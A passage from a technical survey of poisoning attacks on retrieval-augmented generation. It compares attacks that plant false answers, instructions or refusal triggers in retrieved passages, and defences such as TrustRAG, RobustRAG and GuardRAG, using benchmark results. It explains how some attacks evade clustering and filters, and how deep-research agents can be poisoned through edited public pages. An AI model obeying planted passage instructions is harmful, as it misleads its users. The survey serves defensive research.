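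Newer models were not consistently safer either. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer far more often than GPT-4o when a passage contained an instruction to do so. The most effective attack on each model succeeded least often against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash, at 52%, and most often against GPT-5.2, at 94%. These results are a poor basis for predicting how the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.5 would do.

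Zhurekbay and colleagues also averaged the first four models in the table as a "cost-tier" group and the last four as a "frontier" group. Every attack succeeded less often on the frontier group. DenialRAG fell from 83.5% to 53.2%, AuthChain from 73.9% to 49.3% and the plain instruction from 77.8% to 57.8%. The drops were smaller for CorruptRAG-AK, from 76.5% to 64.7%, and single-passage PoisonedRAG, from 54.7% to 42.8%. Results varied widely within the frontier group, where the plain instruction's success ranged from 37% to 94%.

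One proposed explanation for CorruptRAG-AK's smaller drop in attack success is that it presents the false answer as a recent change. A stronger model can use what it learned in training to check a claim that the correct answer was always wrong, but not to rule out a change after training. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

InceptionRAG, by contrast, was much more successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against Llama-2-7B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to it, but the two models also differ in age.

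### More elaborate pipelines

Adding genuine passages to the prompt, or moving the poisoned one, had little effect on DenialRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, always keeping the poisoned passage in the prompt. The attack success rate on Natural Questions stayed between 83% and 93% as the total number of passages rose from one to 20, and between 89% and 95% wherever the poisoned passage was placed among five.

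RSB tests six larger design changes, which affect when the system searches, what it searches for and how it uses the results. These do not include the chunking and reranking that Nie and colleagues found to weaken older attacks. The table gives ASR in per cent on Natural Questions.

| Pipeline | How it works | PoisonedRAG, black-box | Plain instruction, black-box | CorruptRAG-AK | Refusal instruction |
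|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | Searches once, then answers | 62 | 94 | 88 | 85 |
| AAR (fixed sequence) | Same steps, with a retriever adapted to work with many language models | 66 | 100 | 89 | 87 |
| SuRe (branching) | Drafts several answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best | 48 | 67 | 63 | 47 |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | A classifier decides whether the question needs a search | 55 | 94 | 83 | 85 |
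| IRCoT (loop) | Searches again until the response contains an answer | 60 | 94 | 87 | 85 |
| FLARE (loop) | Searches only if the model is unsure of its own answer | 11 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| RQRAG (loop) | Decides whether to search, then splits and clarifies the question | 70 | 71 | 73 | 2 |

IRCoT's repeated searching gave almost no protection. The loop stops when it finds an answer, so a false answer in the first set of passages can end it immediately. Adaptive-RAG also made little difference, probably because its classifier sent most of these questions to the retriever.

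SuRe lowered every rate in the table, since a correct answer can remain among its drafts. But with plain instructions in the corpus, it still answered only 22% of questions correctly, compared with 2% for basic RAG.

RQRAG cut refusals from 85% to 2%, but it answered only 59% of the questions correctly. The other 39% got a response that was neither a refusal nor correct. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore doesn't mean the system answered correctly. Against PoisonedRAG, RQRAG did slightly worse than basic RAG.

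### Why FLARE resists, and what it costs

FLARE first prompts the model to answer without any passages, then calculates the probability the model assigned to its answer. If the probability is above a threshold, FLARE keeps the answer and doesn't search, so a poisoned passage never reaches the model. Otherwise it searches.

On Natural Questions, FLARE's accuracy stayed between 64% and 68% under all seven targeted attacks, while basic RAG's ranged from 1% to 33%. GPT-4o-mini can answer about 68% of these questions from memory, by the earlier estimate, so FLARE seems to have relied mostly on memory.

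The drawback of answering from memory is that the answer lacks the evidence that RAG was meant to supply. On EX-L, the version of Natural Questions with 30 extra correct passages per target question, skipping this evidence caused more errors than the attack did. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% of questions with basic RAG and none with FLARE, but basic RAG answered 89% correctly, compared with 77% for FLARE.

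The questions FLARE protects are also the ones that least need retrieval. A model can't answer questions about a company's private files from its training data, so if its confidence is well calibrated, FLARE would search for the answers and could retrieve poisoned passages. If the model is confident but out of date, FLARE keeps the old answer even when the corpus contains the correction.

### Questions asked in a conversation

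Query inclusion works best when the system searches for roughly the words the attacker copied. In a conversation, the last message may not make sense without earlier ones, so the system rewrites it using the whole dialogue before searching.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn each target question into a five-turn conversation that ends with a question from the user. The table compares the results with those for single questions, using GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Each cell gives ASR followed by retrieval F1.

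| Attack | Single question | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.65 |
| Plain instruction, black-box | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.17 / 0.52 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.48 / 0.64 |
| Refusal instruction | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to rewriting, which makes the search query less similar to the question in the poisoned passage. This explains only part of the drop for the plain instruction. An average of 2.6 poisoned passages still reached the top five (an F1 of 0.52), yet the attack succeeded on only 17% of questions. The instruction contains the original question, so the model may not have applied it to a question worded differently.

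With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plain instruction produced the planted answer in only 2% of conversations. However, the system gave the correct answer in only 15%, and some other response in the remaining 83%.

The refusal rates in conversations are also hard to interpret. The three trigger-based attacks had an F1 of 0.00, so none of their passages reached the model, yet RSB lists success rates for them of 20% to 30% with GPT-4o-mini and 69% to 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Poisoned passages can't have caused those refusals. The refusal instruction's 80% success rate with Claude therefore probably includes many refusals that would have happened without the attack, although its questions came from a different sample.

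### Systems that search repeatedly

In some newer systems, the model plans its own searches and uses the results to choose what to search for next. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning on two such designs, using four open models from 2024 and 2025 and three multi-hop datasets. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's response in at most 10% of cases, because the model could detect that a passage didn't fit and search again. The strongest older attack, which combines several prompt-injection techniques, reached 46% in one setting but 4% or less in most settings.

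Attacks that used a series of documents, each leading the system to search for the next, succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases. When Choi and colleagues merged the series into a single document, the success rate against the reasoning model QwQ-32B on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6%. Repeated searching therefore protects against isolated poisoned passages but gives an attacker several chances to redirect the search.

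The main tests used harmful text as the planted response. A model may be less likely to produce such text than an ordinary false answer, so PoisonedRAG's low success rates are not directly comparable with those in RSB. They also understate the damage. With QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultihopQA, PoisonedRAG produced the planted response in only 2% of cases but lowered accuracy from 57% to 34%.

Deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report, can be vulnerable to a much simpler attack. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that the agents' reports on common topics, such as investments and restaurants, keep drawing on the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages. Adding a short text to one of these pages can make agents promote the attacker's choice in response to many questions. The attacker doesn't need to know how users phrase those questions or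 what the agents search for.

The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that places one unreliable website among real search results. SafeSearch covers 300 cases and three system designs, from fixed search workflows to deep research. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, and misinformation that was hard to verify was the most dangerous. The test guarantees that the website appears in the results, so it measures how well agents judge a bad source but not how difficult it is to get one retrieved.

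### Several attackers with different answers

All these experiments assume a single attacker, but questions worth attacking, such as which product to buy or whom to vote for, may attract several, each wanting a different answer. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this competition with seven attack methods. In each round, two to seven attackers targeted the same question. The researchers rotated the false answers among the attackers so that none benefited from an easier one.

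They scored each method with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strengths from the results of contests. If method $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, its chance of beating method $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The table gives the main results, which are for LLaMA-3-8B (2024) on Natural Questions. GASLITE is a 2024 attack on dense retrieval, AdvDecoding writes readable adversarial text, and CorpusPoison is Zhong and colleagues' method with a false answer added.

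| Method | ASR alone | ASR in competition | Retrieval F1 alone | Retrieval F1 in competition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
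| ContentPoison | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.56 |

White-box PoisonedRAG was almost as successful as GASLITE when each attacked the corpus alone, but GASLITE has an estimated 83% chance of winning when they compete, based on their strengths. Attackers compete for the same few retrieval places, and PoisonedRAG lost most of them, as its F1 shows. GASLITE's success rate also dropped, which is harder to explain because its passages still filled nearly every place. In separate tests with two to four attackers, GASLITE's success rate stayed above 80%.

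Some fall in ASR is unavoidable when attackers compete, since a response usually contains only one attacker's answer. If rounds of every size were equally common, they would have 4.5 attackers on average, and evenly matched methods would each succeed at most about 22% of the time. The rates in the table would then mean that some attacker's answer appeared in roughly 60% of rounds, so competition doesn't make the system's answers safe.

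Chen and colleagues conclude that single-attacker success rates poorly predict which method will win when attackers compete. But in their main results, ranking the methods by competitive strength instead of single-attacker success rate only swaps AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG, whose strengths are nearly equal. A second experiment, in which attackers prepared for several phrasings of a question and faced new ones, supports the conclusion better. White-box PoisonedRAG had the highest success rate alone, at 87%, but came fourth in competition, at 7%.

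RSB's rankings have the same limitation, because it tests each attack with only genuine passages competing for retrieval. Its success rates estimate what an attacker can achieve on a question nobody else is targeting. When another attacker targets the same question, an attack that ranks well in RSB can fail because the rival's passages displace its own from the top-k.

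## Defences and which attacks each one stops

Some defences reword the question or delete suspicious passages, and others change how the model uses the passages it receives. Each relies on a difference between poisoned and genuine text, so an attack gets through if its text lacks that difference. Zhang and colleagues ran RSB's 13 attacks against seven defences. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for ten of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

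| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Perplexity filter | Vector-length filter | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 62 | 60 | 61 | 57 | 58 | 31 | 5 |
| Plain instruction, black-box | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 41 | 42 | 28 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 | 96 | 90 | 90 | 53 | 59 | 25 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 83 | 89 | 89 | 62 | 69 | 26 | 4 |
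| Refusal, instruction | 85 | 88 | 85 | 85 | 7 | 8 | 53 | 1 |
| Refusal, auxiliary model | 87 | 97 | 88 | 87 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Refusal, search | 59 | 55 | 63 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 8 | 49 | 2 |
| BadRAG | 35 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Phantom | 0 | 30 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are much better at stopping attacks that cause refusals than attacks that cause false answers. RobustRAG is better than either of them against false answers but worse against refusals. TrustRAG keeps the success rate of every attack in the table at 5% or less, but it has a drawback that the table doesn't show.

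### Rewording the question

In the paraphrasing defence, a language model rewrites the user's question, and the system searches and answers using the new version. This helps only against attacks that depend on the question's exact wording, such as AgentPoison, because rewriting probably damages its optimised trigger. Paraphrasing roughly halved AgentPoison's success rate on Natural Questions and cut it from 100% to 25% on HotpotQA. It doesn't help against query inclusion, because a dense retriever also gives high scores to passages that match the question's meaning.

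Paraphrasing the questions raised CorruptRAG-AS's success rate from 89% to 96%, probably because the system retrieved its poisoned passages more often. Without a defence, those passages reached the model for only about 90% of the questions, and paraphrasing seems to have retrieved them for some of the rest. Google searches are often fragments, and a paraphrase written as a full sentence may be closer to the prose of a poisoned passage. The success rate also rose on BoolQ, from 84% to 94%.

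Phantom's poisoned passages probably did not cause its 30% refusal rate, because they never reached the top five in the undefended test. The rewording itself may have made some questions harder to answer.

### Filters for odd text and long vectors

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right)$$

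A perplexity filter flags every passage whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose, so the filter can catch text that an attacker built token by token, but it misses fluent false passages. The vector-length filter flags every passage whose vector is longer than a threshold.

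Two error rates describe such a filter. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine passages that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of poisoned passages that it misses:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$FP$ and $TN$ count the genuine passages that the filter flags and lets through, respectively, and $TP$ and $FN$ count the poisoned ones that it flags and lets through. Suppose the retriever returns four poisoned passages and six genuine ones, and the filter flags three of each. The false-negative rate is then 25% and the false-positive rate is 50%. A filter that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of 100%, and both filters came close to these rates against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions.

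Zhang and colleagues blame the variety of the corpus, which makes it hard to find one threshold that works for every source. The vector-length filter also had little to detect, because RSB uses cosine similarity by default, which gives attackers no reason to lengthen vectors. Using the dot product would be a better test of this filter.

The perplexity filter was more effective on HotpotQA, where it cut BadRAG's success rate from 30% to 1%. It also removed all of AgentPoison's passages there, but the system still refused 57% of the questions. Those passages had made up all five retrieved results, so removing them probably left the model with nothing to answer from. A denial-of-service attack can succeed even after a filter removes every poisoned passage, unless the filter retrieves replacements.

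Researchers disagree about how well perplexity separates clean documents from poisoned ones. Shafran and colleagues found clearly different values for the two, but Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found considerable overlap. Both may be right, because some of Shafran and colleagues' blockers are strings of arbitrary tokens, while a language model writes PoisonedRAG's payloads.

### Asking the model to judge its sources

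RSB's version of InstructRAG changes the prompt to tell the model to explain how its answer follows from the passages, judge whether they are useful, and answer from its own knowledge if they are useless or harmful. In the original method, *InstructRAG* (2024), a model first writes explanations of how known answers follow from noisy passages. The answering model is then given these explanations as examples or trained on them.

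AstuteRAG compares the retrieved passages with the model's memory. *Astute RAG* (2024) proposed it for unreliable search results in general, rather than for a particular attacker. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes its three stages. The model first writes passages from memory. It then merges them with the retrieved ones, recording the source of each, and looks for agreement and conflict. Finally, it drafts an answer from each group of passages and chooses the most reliable answer.

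InstructRAG and AstuteRAG both cut the success rate of the refusal instruction from 85% to under 10%, but CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 62% of the time against InstructRAG and 69% against AstuteRAG. This is probably because a refusal passage offers no competing answer, so the model can fall back on its own knowledge. Passages that promote a false answer also include evidence for it, and CorruptRAG's evidence includes a reason to think that the model's own knowledge is out of date.

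Both methods therefore need a model that already knows the answer. Under AstuteRAG, targeted attacks succeeded on at most 21% of BoolQ questions but on 58% to 97% of HotpotQA questions. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4o-mini, by the earlier estimate, can answer more BoolQ questions than HotpotQA questions from memory. The model would know little about a company's private files, so even the good results against attacks that cause refusals might disappear there.

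### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits how far one poisoned passage can spread its influence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call the rule "isolate-then-aggregate". The version for short answers has five steps:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, in the simplest case one passage per group, and have the model answer from each group alone.
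2. Discard every response that says "I don't know", leaving $n$ responses.
3. Extract the keywords from each response, and count how many responses contain each keyword.
4. Keep the keywords whose count is at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where the operator sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
5. Have the model answer the question from those keywords, without the passages.

Counting a keyword only once per response stops an attacker from gaining votes by repeating it. The table shows the outcome for three possible sets of five passages when the question is which mountain is the highest, the attacker's answer is Fuji, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$.

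| Top five | Responses kept | Threshold | Count for Everest | Count for Fuji | Keywords kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine passages with the answer, one poisoned | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 | Everest |
| One genuine passage with the answer, four poisoned | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | Fuji |
| One genuine passage with the answer, three irrelevant, one poisoned | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |

The rule removes the false answer before the last step when one passage is poisoned and four are good, but it removes the correct answer when four are poisoned. In the third case, one passage supports the correct answer, one is poisoned and three are irrelevant. The irrelevant passages produce no usable response, so the correct and false answers tie. This case is closer to Natural Questions, where most questions have only one supporting passage in the top five.

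Zhou and colleagues tested the defences at increasing poison rates, using PoisonedRAG against Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Their 20% poison rate corresponds to one inserted passage. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Defence | 20% poison | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| InstructRAG | 37 | 45 | 56 | 56 | 69 |
| AstuteRAG | 11 | 18 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
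| RobustRAG | 27 | 46 | 63 | 75 | 83 |
| TrustRAG | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RobustRAG's protection weakens as its voting rule predicts. In RSB, however, it held PoisonedRAG's success rate to 31%, even though an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. This may be because RSB used a weak auxiliary model to write the poisoned passages. Many of them couldn't produce the false answer on their own, and RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately before combining the results.

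A different explanation seems likely for CorruptRAG-AK, whose success rate fell from 88% to 26%. Its passages name the correct answer to dismiss it, so both answers can remain as keywords, while the last step removes the claim that one of them is outdated. Accuracy was still only 46%, and the remaining 28% of questions got some other response.

The refusal instruction still succeeded on 53% of questions under RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues designed the system to discard "I don't know" responses, so a single passage that triggers one should do little harm. RSB's attacker inserts five such passages. If all five reach the model, every response is a refusal, and the last step has no keywords to use. The other two refusal attacks succeeded on 11% of questions, but the poisoned passages may have caused few of these refusals. On the EX-L version of Natural Questions, where refusal passages are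 rarely retrieved, RobustRAG refused 11% to 13% of questions, compared with 1% to 4% for the undefended system.

### What RobustRAG's certificate guarantees

Defences often look strong until someone designs an attack against them. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem for some questions by proving a lower bound on the quality of the answer. Let $\mathcal{R}(k')$ be every response that the system could give after an attacker puts up to $k'$ passages into the top-k, with any content and in any position. Let $M(r,a)$ score response $r$ against the correct answer $a$, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The certificate is a number $\tau$ such that

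$$M(r,a)\ \geq\ \tau\quad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal{R}(k')$$

If $\tau = 1$, no attacker within the limit can make the system answer wrongly, even one who knows the defence, the model and the corpus.

A multiple-choice question with a simple majority vote shows how the proof works. The attacker's $k'$ passages push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving $k-k'$ genuine votes. If one answer leads the genuine votes by more than $k'$, the attacker can't overturn it. With five passages and one poisoned, genuine votes of 4–0 or 3–1 are safe, but 2–1–1 is not, because the lead is only one. With four poisoned passages, there is one genuine vote against four poisoned ones, so no certificate is possible.

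The keyword version sorts the genuine keywords in a similar way. Some have counts high enough to always pass the threshold, and others have counts too low for the attacker to lift over it. The attacker controls only whether those in between pass. The certification procedure tries every combination of these in-between keywords, generates the answer for each and takes the lowest score as $\tau$. If there are too many combinations to try, it sets $\tau$ to 0.

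On RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could certify that the answer would stay correct under attack. An ordinary RAG system answered 69% correctly without an attack, but none of its answers were certified. These tests mostly allowed one poisoned passage among ten.

The limit applies to poisoned passages in the top-k, so a guarantee for one doesn't cover an attacker who inserts five and gets them all retrieved. Xiang and colleagues state that the problem is solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber poisoned ones. For most Natural Questions targets at k = 5, a single poisoned passage is enough to break that condition. The calculation also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, so it can describe performance on a test set but can't certify an answer to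 a live question.

### Deleting clusters of similar passages

TrustRAG does not need most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. An attacker who inserts several passages for one question usually writes them all with the same method and to produce the same false answer, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG's first stage uses k-means to split the retrieved passages into two groups and deletes a group whose vectors are unusually close together. It also checks how many words the passages in a group share, to avoid deleting a group that mixes one poisoned passage with genuine ones.

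In the second stage, the model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting information and selects which source to rely on. This stage provides most of the protection against a single poisoned passage. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, an attack with one PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 50% of the time against the first stage alone and 9% of the time against both stages. When the poison rate was 100%, the first stage alone reduced the success rate to 6%.

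The whole process took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. RobustRAG took nearly 12 times as long, because it calls the model once per passage and once more at the end.

### What TrustRAG costs in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report, based on TrustRAG's logs, that its first stage often deletes every retrieved passage, even when all are genuine. In many settings, TrustRAG's accuracy was below that of an unattacked system, and most of the drops were above 20%. For the questions used in the refusal attacks on Natural Questions, TrustRAG's accuracy was 74% to 76%, compared with 99% for ordinary RAG without an attack.

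When tested against Phantom, TrustRAG deleted 26% of the genuine passages on Natural Questions and 50% on MS MARCO. Phantom gives a better measure of false positives than most attacks, because none of its passages reached the top five. TrustRAG's false-positive rate on Natural Questions looks low for most attacks because poison had filled most of the top five, leaving few genuine passages to delete.

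On the EX-M version of Natural Questions, the rate was between 78% and 100%. The extra correct passages there are so alike that they probably form the kind of tight group that TrustRAG deletes, which would remove the protection they provide. On EX-L, adding TrustRAG left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 3% but cut accuracy from 89% to 73%.

Zhou and colleagues' own tests show no such loss. On clean Natural Questions, TrustRAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 82%. But the model scored 70% without retrieval, so deleting passages could hardly lower its accuracy there. Their HotpotQA result is stronger evidence, because retrieval raised accuracy from 38% to 71%, and accuracy with TrustRAG was 74%. In RSB's Phantom test on HotpotQA, by contrast, accuracy under TrustRAG was 59%, compared with 98% for ordinary RAG without an attack. The two HotpotQA tests used different answering models and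 questions, and the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

A dataset that the model can't answer from memory gives a more direct test. With no attack in place, *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, whose questions concern fictional events.

| Dataset | Passages TrustRAG deleted | Accuracy, ordinary RAG | Accuracy, TrustRAG | Accuracy, no retrieval |
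|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91.5% | 29.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| HotpotQA | 12.8% | 49.1% | 43.7% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed almost all the benefit of retrieval. Tuning didn't fix this, as accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6% across thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99. RAG systems are often built to give a model information it has never seen, and such systems should get results closer to those on NeoQA than those on HotpotQA.

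### Looking for the copied question

Most of the attacks in RSB's table put the target question in the poisoned passage, but none of RSB's seven defences checks for it. Jung and colleagues tested a filter that compares each stretch of a retrieved passage with the user's question and deletes the passage if any stretch matches closely enough. The filter cut the success rate of attacks that include the question to below 12% on every dataset and open-weight model they tried. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, because genuine passages rarely contain a user's whole question, although a help page that uses common questions as headings would.

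CamoDocs, the paper's own attack, leaves the question out of its passages. It mixes false statements with genuine-looking text on the same topic and changes some words to spread the passages' vectors apart, which also defeats clustering. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker inserts ten passages per question for PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs, and one for the other two attacks. The LLM filter is a second language model that screens the passages.

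| Attack | Copied-question filter | RobustRAG | LLM filter | Reranking | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 7.6 | 52.9 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 8.2 |
| Plain instruction | 5.4 | 43.2 | 31.4 | 70.1 | 7.9 |
| CorruptRAG | 5.5 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 30.0 |
| CamoDocs | 75.2 | 53.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 | 29.1 |

CorruptRAG does as well as CamoDocs against TrustRAG, but it uses one poisoned passage instead of ten and needs no tuning. TrustRAG detects poison by clustering passages, and a single passage doesn't form a cluster. When Jung and colleagues gave CorruptRAG ten passages, its success rate against TrustRAG fell from 30.0% to 8.3%. Inserting more passages does help an attacker against RobustRAG, which relies on voting.

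Leaving out the question makes the attack less successful on average. Over the seven defences in the study, CamoDocs had an average success rate of 32% on Natural Questions, compared with 42% for PoisonedRAG, and 25% on MS MARCO, compared with 43%. An attacker who doesn't know which defence a system uses might still prefer CamoDocs, because no defence in the study reduced its success rate below 9% on any dataset with this model, whereas the copied-question filter nearly eliminates the other attacks.

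The CamoDocs attack still works on newer models. On HotpotQA, its success rate averaged 62% across the seven defences with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Against TrustRAG, the rates were 24% and 8%, so the same defence can protect one model much better than another.

### Newer defences and the attacks used to test them

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds a measure of each document's reliability, such as its search rank. It looks for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other, favouring the more reliable ones. For large collections of results, it draws weighted samples and combines the answers. Its provable guarantees, like RobustRAG's, assume a limit on the amount of poison. Search rank is also a weak sign of reliability when an attacker has written a passage to rank highly.

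*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei et al., 2026) tested ReliabilityRAG against black-box PoisonedRAG with ten retrieved passages. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 16% of questions when three passages were poisoned and on 46% when five were, compared with only 30% for five poisoned passages without the defence. The paper proposes a competing defence, but a method that looks for the largest consistent set of passages should weaken as the poisoned share approaches half.

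GuardRAG returns to clustering. It retrieves twice as many passages as usual, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, with a distance threshold that it recalculates for each question. It then gives each group $C_i$ a suspicion score:

$$S_i = \cos(\mathbf{q},\boldsymbol{\mu}_i)\cdot\log(|C_i|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the question's vector, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ is the group's centre, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of its passages from that centre, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A large, tight group that closely matches the question scores highest. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring group that has at least three members.

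Averaged over six models, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 1% to 8% of questions, depending on the dataset. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 6% to 16%, and POISONCRAFT, which tunes a suffix to get its passages retrieved, succeeded on 2% to 5%. The extra passages matter because they replace those the filter removes. In a test on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, clustering ten passages instead of five raised accuracy from 60% to 86%.

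Jiao and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence, GuardRAG. Splitting the five poisoned passages into two different-looking groups had a success rate of only 6%, but an attacker who could see GuardRAG's output and choose passages accordingly reached 23%. GuardRAG also deleted many correct passages when the corpus contained several paraphrases of the same evidence, and accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 72%.

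All of these attacks insert five passages. GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so a lone CorruptRAG passage or blocker document should survive unless it is grouped with at least two others. The evaluation includes no refusal or trigger-based attacks, so GuardRAG's low rates apply only to attacks that coordinate passages to produce a false answer.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, look for single passages with too much influence. They train the retriever to rank synthetic poison lower, then add a filter that answers the question once with all k passages and once more without each passage in turn. Passage $i$ gets the score

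$$A_i = (1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a passage whose removal changes the answer ($s_i = 0.4$) and lowers the uncertainty by 0.3 scores 0.75. One whose removal changes almost nothing ($s_i = 0.95$) scores 0.05. The system discards the highest-scoring passage.

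The measured ASR was zero in every completed test with the filter. But without any defence, the dense retrievers' rates were only 3% to 10%, because the poison consisted of simple rewrites of genuine passages. Kumar and colleagues did not test PoisonedRAG, and they exclude embedded instructions, jamming, triggers and gradient-tuned passages from the defence's scope. They also acknowledge that the filter cannot detect poisoned passages that support one another. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score close to zero. Five PoisonedRAG passages are an extreme case of this. At k = 5, the filter also needs six model calls per question.

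RevPRAG trains a classifier to detect poisoned answers from the model's activations, the values its network computes while generating an answer. The method makes no assumptions about how a passage looks, but it needs examples of poisoned answers for training and access to the model's internals, which outside operators don't have for most commercial models. A classifier trained on false answers may miss refusals, as well as payloads unlike those in its training set.

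*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a defence used after an attack has succeeded. When someone reports a wrong answer, the method searches the corpus for the passages that caused it so that the operator can delete them. This protects later users but not those who already received the wrong answer, and it depends on somebody noticing the error. A refusal contains no false claim for users to report, so a refusal attack could continue for a long time before anyone began a search.

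## Whether reported success and detection rates measure protection

Almost every published defence works in its authors' own tests. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on protecting RAG systems from poisoning, data leaks and other threats, of which 108 report an improvement. Authors nearly always test their own defence against attacks they implemented themselves, so only one of the 118 papers raised little concern about independence. In 72 papers, the results are single figures with no measure of uncertainty.

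Two studies from October 2026 examine what reported success and detection rates mean. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) examines what a defence does to each answer. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tests whether detectors recognise poison or only the way researchers built it.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Dahal and Xiong test each question with clean and poisoned passages, both with and without the defence, keeping the attacker's answer and the model the same. Let $r_{c0}$ be the share of responses that give the attacker's answer when the passages are clean and there is no defence, and $r_{c1}$ the share when the defence is added. Let $r_{p0}$ and $r_{p1}$ be the corresponding shares for poisoned passages.

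Prevention, $P$, is the share of all questions on which the attack succeeds without the defence and fails with it. Introduction, $J$, is the share on which the attack fails without the defence and succeeds with it. The net reduction is

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}$$

and the change on clean passages is

$$H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$$

The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG's passages and Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, TrustRAG prevented 20 of the attacker's answers but introduced 20 others, so the total number of attacker's answers stayed at 60. With five poisoned passages per question, it prevented 65 and introduced one, and the total fell from 96 to 32.

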